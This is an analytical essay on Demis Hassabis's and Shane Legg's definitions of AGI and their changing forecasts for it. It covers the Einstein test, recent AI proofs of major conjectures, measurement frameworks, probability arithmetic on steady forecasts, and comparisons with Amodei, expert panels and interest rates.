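Part of the difficulty is that small errors build up, as they do in other long tasks, because the system generates each moment from the ones before it. Another part is that long-term planning needs rougher predictions about people, money and institutions. Someone deciding whether to take a degree, for example, doesn't picture every second of the next four years. A convincing video is weak evidence that a system can make these rougher predictions.

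### Invention and the Einstein test

Hassabis wants a system that could invent Go, not just play a new move in it, as AlphaGo did with Move 37. He would ask the system for a beautiful game that takes five minutes to learn and many lifetimes to master, and hope to get Go back. He told Y Combinator that today's systems clearly couldn't do this, then conceded that they might if a brilliant enough person used them. If so, nothing would be missing from the systems themselves.

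The Einstein test applies the same demand to science. Developers would train a system only on what people knew before one of Einstein's discoveries and see whether it made the discovery itself. Reports disagree on the details because Hassabis has varied them:

- In January 2025 he asked whether a system could have come up with relativity from the information Einstein had, and gave no year.
- At IISc on 17 February 2026 he set the cut-off at 1911 and asked for general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. (A misprint in the transcript turns 1915 into 1950.)
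- With Manyika he chose 1910 and the same theory.
- In April 2026 he chose 1901 and Einstein's work of 1905, including special relativity.

Kanchwala's October report gives the 1911 version. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) gives the 1901 version but dates it to February, which doesn't match the IISc transcript.

A system with a 1911 cut-off could read about special relativity and about Einstein's 1907 insight that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, the starting point of general relativity. It could also check its theory against Mercury's orbit, which astronomers already knew drifts slightly more than Newton's laws predict. A system with a 1901 cut-off would have none of Einstein's work on relativity to build on.

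In April Hassabis suggested that maybe somebody should run the test. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something similar by training a small model on about 22 billion words of old text. Some of its answers about light were insightful, but it also explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers. The result doesn't settle much, because modern models learn from trillions of words, and a model trained on so little text may fail for lack of practice in reasoning. A larger attempt could have the opposite problem and overstate the model's ability. If a system produced a thousand theories and a physicist picked out the one that looked like relativity, the physicist would have supplied the crucial judgement.

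AI has solved famous open problems faster than Hassabis expected. In April he guessed that it might be a couple of years from solving something like the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. A proof made with AI arrived in November. OpenAI had already released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October, with a formal version in Lean. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard, so no fast method can do it unless P = NP. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

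Hassabis's distinction between answering a question and asking one still holds after these results. Bernhard Riemann and Subhash Khot, who proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002, had already stated what to prove. No program can check whether a conjecture is worth a lifetime of work the way Lean can check a proof. Mathematicians came to care about Unique Games because they found, over years, that so many other results depended on it. Hassabis told Y Combinator that producing a new set of problems as deep as the Millennium Prize problems would be "another level harder" than solving one.

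Still, the distinction is less clear than Hassabis suggests. A long proof requires thinking of intermediate statements that nobody had considered, and a new construction is an invention in the ordinary sense. The autumn proofs therefore show part of the creativity he found missing, though not whether AI can choose a good problem on its own.

### Do the gaps need breakthroughs?

Engineering and scale might be enough to close all of these gaps, a possibility to which Hassabis himself gives even odds. Reasoning was a gap in January 2025, and laboratories closed much of it with more reinforcement learning and test-time compute. Continual learning is the strongest reason to doubt that scale will be enough, because a larger model's weights are just as fixed after training as a smaller one's. But frequent retraining and well-organised notes might approximate continual learning well enough that few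 users would notice the difference.

On the Davos panel, Amodei described another route, in which models that are good at programming and AI research help build their successors. If that works, AI could find the missing ideas without a long wait. Hassabis thought it was still unclear whether models could do this "without a human in the loop".

A second objection is that nobody can check a claim about "one or two breakthroughs". Hassabis told Kantrowitz that scaling up "also involves innovation". If an improved version of Nested Learning solved continual learning next year, he could call it a breakthrough and a rival could call it engineering. Even odds between no breakthroughs and one or two would also fit either outcome. The objection is right about the number, but it doesn't apply to the list of gaps, since researchers can test whether a system learns or plans without deciding whether the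 idea behind it was a breakthrough.

Legg co-wrote a paper proposing such tests, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), which divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The researchers propose giving the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting what percentage of people each system outperforms in each faculty. Because the faculties are scored separately, strong reasoning can't make up for poor memory. A faculty's score could still hide a failure on a single task, however, so beating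 the median person in all ten wouldn't by itself satisfy Legg's definition of minimal AGI.

The framework assesses what a system can do, including with its built-in tools, regardless of the mechanism. A model that learned a job by keeping notes would therefore get full credit. Creativity isn't among the ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues would test related abilities, such as producing many distinct ideas, but they doubt that anyone can isolate and measure creativity objectively, which leaves Hassabis's most demanding requirement largely to expert judgement. They also found large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, social cognition and learning, so outsiders might not have a good way to check a laboratory's claim to have solved continual learning.

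## When they expect AGI

In October 2026 Hassabis said he expected AGI within two to three years, despite the gaps he had listed. On 25 November Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at about 65%. Both men had been more cautious earlier in the year, so their older figures are out of date.

### Hassabis's forecasts

Hassabis usually gives a number of years from the day he is speaking. The last column converts his statements to calendar years.

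| When | What he said | Implied years |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Five to ten years | About 2030 to 2035 |
| 2025 | "Probably three to five years away" | About 2028 to 2030 |
| January 2026, Davos | "The same kind of timeline" as a 50% chance by the end of the decade; later, "five to 10 years" | Even odds by 2030; 2031 to 2036 |
| April 2026 | A very good chance within five years | By spring 2031 |
| May 2026, Stanford | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
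| July 2026, Semafor interview | Two to five years | 2028 to 2031 |
| 14 July 2026, essay | "Probably only a few short years away" | No number |
| October 2026, Wall Street Journal | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

The two Davos statements, both in the World Economic Forum's transcript of one panel, don't fit together well. If Hassabis gave even odds of AGI by the end of 2030, half of his probability fell before his range began, five years out in January 2031. He was speaking loosely, and none of these ranges should be read as a precise interval.

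Reports disagree about what Hassabis forecast between Davos and October. According to Kanchwala, the Wall Street Journal gave his earlier 2026 forecast as three to five years, while other outlets cited longer ones. A Chinese report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), attributes "three to five years" to the Stanford talk, with an error of no more than a year. In the transcript McDowell published, Hassabis instead says 2030, plus or minus a year. From May 2026, that is roughly three to five years away, so the Chinese report has the dates about right but counts the margin of error twice.

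Hassabis had also given the shorter range before. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a sceptical Effective Altruism Forum post that seems to date from autumn 2025, quotes him as saying "probably three to five years away". His forecasts have therefore moved back and forth, though they have mostly shortened since January 2026.

The forecasts have shortened partly because time has passed. Someone who believed in May that AGI would arrive between 2029 and 2031 could say "two to five years" in October without having changed their mind. Hassabis had given the two-to-five-year range by mid-July, according to The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*. In October he barely moved the near end of his range but dropped 2030 and 2031 from the far end, so his forecast had changed. He told the Journal that he was "updating nearer and nearer".

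He attached no probability to the new range. In April he said he had a probability distribution for the date, but the only part he described was a very good chance of AGI within five years. It is therefore unclear how much AGI in 2032 would now surprise him.

### Legg's forecast since 2009

Legg made his forecast before DeepMind was founded. Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, reported that Legg expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036. Legg started from the growth of computing power and predicted that computers performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would be commonplace by 2020. That was too optimistic, since no supercomputer reached this speed on the standard ranking until 2022.

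On the last day of 2011 Legg wrote on his blog that he was leaving the forecast unchanged. He described it as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025, assuming that nothing like a nuclear war intervened. A log-normal curve rises quickly and has a long tail of late dates, so its peak (the mode) comes before its halfway point (the median), and the mean comes later still. If all three are measured from the same starting date, they obey

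median = (mean² × mode)^(1/3)

Counting from the start of 2012, the curve has a mean of 16 years and a mode of 13, so its median is about 14.9 years, or the end of 2026. It puts about 43% of the probability before 2026 and 57% before 2028. The usual summary, "50% by 2028", is therefore slightly later than what he wrote.

In the same post, Legg also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, would have learned nearly all of these abilities, and could solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019, separate systems could do most of these things, but none did them all. Models that could see, listen and talk became common a few years after his deadline.

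Legg told Patel in 2023 that he still saw a 50-50 chance of AGI by 2028, according to a news report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. On Google DeepMind's podcast on 11 December 2025, he gave the same odds for minimal AGI. He thought it could arrive in roughly two years and that full AGI would follow three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. In earlier posts, he had written about "human level" AI. If he meant something more demanding than minimal AGI, he has since given the same odds for an easier target.

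In September 2026 he repeated his 50% estimate in a Financial Times interview and rejected the claims that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had introduced GPT-6 Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, interpreted this as a claim about how people will look back on the moment, since Brockman didn't say that OpenAI had tested Astra for AGI and that it had passed.

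Legg judged the new models by OpenAI's definition of AGI, a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work. He said that in his view they were impressive but didn't meet it, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). This is a stronger reply than saying Astra failed his own strict test, because OpenAI can't dismiss it as a quarrel over words. But it was a judgement, and he offered no measurement of how much valuable work Astra can do.

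Ten weeks later, on 25 November, he changed his estimate and said the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 was about 65%.

The size of this change depends on what he had meant by "by 2028". If he meant the start of 2028, which fits his December 2025 estimate of "roughly two years", he went from 50% to 65%. If he meant the end of 2028, the change is larger because the new deadline is a year earlier. For example, if in mid-September he saw a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, with a constant monthly chance until it arrived, he would have given it about a 32% chance of arriving before 2028. His 65% in November would be about double that.

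### What a steady forecast implies

Keeping a forecast of AGI by a fixed deadline at 50% for years amounts to growing more optimistic, because the chance should fall as time passes without AGI. Suppose there are 100 equally likely dates for AGI, with 30 before 2026, 20 between 2026 and the deadline, and 50 after it. The chance of meeting the deadline starts at 50%. If 2026 begins without AGI, the first 30 dates are ruled out and only 20 of the remaining 70 meet the deadline, so the chance falls to 29%.

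A forecaster who still says 50% at that point must have seen encouraging evidence. The odds have fallen to 20:50, so returning to 1:1 would take evidence that is two and a half times as likely if AGI is going to meet the deadline as if it isn't. Reaching 65% would take evidence that is 4.6 times as likely.

Legg's own curve from 2011 gives a similar result. It put the chance of AGI at 43% before 2026 and 57% before 2028. Once 2026 began without AGI, the chance of it arriving in the next two years was 14/57 (14 points out of the 57 remaining after 2025), or 25%. By late November 2026 only 13 months of that period remained, and the same curve gives them about 15%. Raising that to 65% requires multiplying the odds by about ten.

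That isn't unreasonable. Since 2011 Legg has seen language models arrive, along with agents that do useful office work, and a forecaster who had expected much slower progress would have to update a great deal. But a person can also keep a number because they are known for it, and outsiders can't tell this apart from careful updating. In November Legg gave up a figure he had defended for well over a decade, which is some evidence against that explanation.

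### What changed their minds

At Stanford in May, Hassabis said his reasons were that agents had become useful and that several other technologies had arrived early. He stressed that it wasn't "any one thing".

His reasons for the October change are less clear. 澎湃新闻 gives progress at Isomorphic Labs as one reason. In February the company claimed more than twice AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases of predicting how proteins bind to other molecules, such as drugs, and in May it raised $2.1 billion. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026), which quotes more of the interview, reports that Hassabis found it astonishing that AI drug design works at all. But neither report quotes him connecting this to his AGI date, and the success of a specialised drug-design system is weak evidence about whether a general one can learn a new job.

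He doesn't seem to have lowered his standard for AGI when he shortened the forecast. InternetUA reports that he still wanted AGI to think consistently and produce original ideas, unlike current models. On the Davos panel, he had also counted working robots as part of AGI, which makes two to three years a bolder forecast than it would be for software alone.

Legg gave no reason in his November replies. In September he had already said that AI capabilities were advancing very fast and must not outrun safety measures. The autumn's mathematical proofs may have impressed him, but we can only guess whether they changed his forecast.

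Neither man credited reasoning models by name when he shortened his forecast. Hassabis credited them indirectly, because the agents he praised are largely reasoning models that can use tools and act over many steps.

### How far to trust the forecasts

Legg published his forecast before he co-founded DeepMind, so commercial interest can't explain its origin. It could still affect when he and Hassabis revise their forecasts. Both now have public projects that depend on AGI being close. The DeepMind Institute introduces itself with the words "As we near AGI, we urgently need interdisciplinary thinking". In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed an American standards body that would examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release and could coordinate a slowdown. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*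 (2026) called the essay a personal manifesto. A short forecast makes the proposal more urgent, whether or not it helps Google's sales.

It is harder to tell how Google's position in the race affected Hassabis's forecasts. In January he said he had always been confident that the company would return to the top of the leaderboards. By summer its main new model was months late and two of its best-known researchers had left for rivals. His forecasts became bolder as Google's lead disappeared, so he was probably reacting to the whole field, including competitors' models, rather than mainly advertising Google's lead. But the leaders of a lab that is behind also have reasons to tell their staff that AGI is near.

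One of the Effective Altruism Forum post's two objections to such forecasts in general is the poor record of past predictions. Researchers in the 1950s thought they could make major progress on AI in a single summer, and in March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by September, which the post says was not true even at Anthropic. But within months of that deadline, some of the company's engineers had stopped writing code themselves, so Amodei was much closer on the trend than on the date.

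Some predictions have also been too conservative. The Riemann hypothesis was resolved about seven months after Hassabis guessed that such a problem might take AI a couple of years. Todd argued in October that almost everyone had underestimated recent AI progress. Adding a few years to company leaders' predictions would therefore have been a poor rule in 2026, though it would have worked well for most of the history of AI.

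The post's more serious objection is that Hassabis expects AGI within a few years, though he says it still needs breakthroughs and doesn't seem sure that his list of them is complete. It is hard to predict when a breakthrough that nobody has made yet will arrive. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and it took about five years to lead to ChatGPT. If AGI needs another idea as important as the transformer, and that idea takes as long to develop, somebody must already have had it for AGI to arrive by 2029.

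Hassabis's position is still coherent if he thinks AGI may need no new idea, a possibility he gave even odds in April. Suppose the chance of AGI by late 2029 is 80% if existing methods are enough and 30% if they aren't. With even odds, the overall chance is 55%. Someone more confident than Hassabis that something fundamental is missing would give a figure closer to 30%. The disagreement is mostly about whether current methods are enough and how quickly AI can speed up research, and much less about how to interpret the past year's progress.

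Different definitions also complicate comparing the two founders' forecasts. In December 2025, Legg's timetable put full AGI at about 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI came on schedule, which agreed well with Hassabis's estimate of five to ten years. If Legg still expects a gap of three to six years, minimal AGI at the end of 2027 would mean full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Hassabis, whose standard is close to full AGI, now expects it by late 2029, earlier than that range for Legg.

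### Forecasts from outside Google

Amodei has predicted earlier dates than Hassabis, and his forecasts have changed less. In January 2025, according to Kanchwala, he forecast that AI would outperform nearly everyone at nearly everything in two or three years. At Davos a year later, he said that AI better than humans at everything might take one to two years, "maybe a little longer". Both forecasts imply a date of about 2027 or early 2028. His January 2026 estimate was several years shorter than Hassabis's "five to 10 years", but by October Hassabis had moved his own forecast early enough to close most of the gap.

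Amodei said at Davos that he and Hassabis disagreed mainly about how soon AI that writes code would speed up the development of its successors. He accepted that making chips and training models would still take time. Hassabis agreed that AI could improve itself this way in coding and mathematics, but thought that other fields might need AGI first. He also thought that robots would slow the process because somebody has to build and test the hardware.

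In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, gave a later median date for AGI than the company leaders did. The panel used a stricter definition of AGI, which takes longer to meet, so only part of the gap reflects disagreement about the pace of progress. The panel also answered before the autumn's proofs.

Financial markets provide another comparison. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that economists would expect imminent explosive growth to show up in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. A standard model of saving gives the real rate as

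r = ρ + θg

where g is the expected growth of consumption, ρ measures impatience, and θ measures how strongly people prefer a steady standard of living. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% lifts the real rate from 3% to 11%. Roytburg's headline says that the market "doesn't care" about Huang's declaration. This is evidence against an economic explosion that investors can see coming, but much weaker evidence against Legg's forecast, because a system could match ordinary people at every cognitive task and still cost too much, or spread too slowly, to make growth jump.
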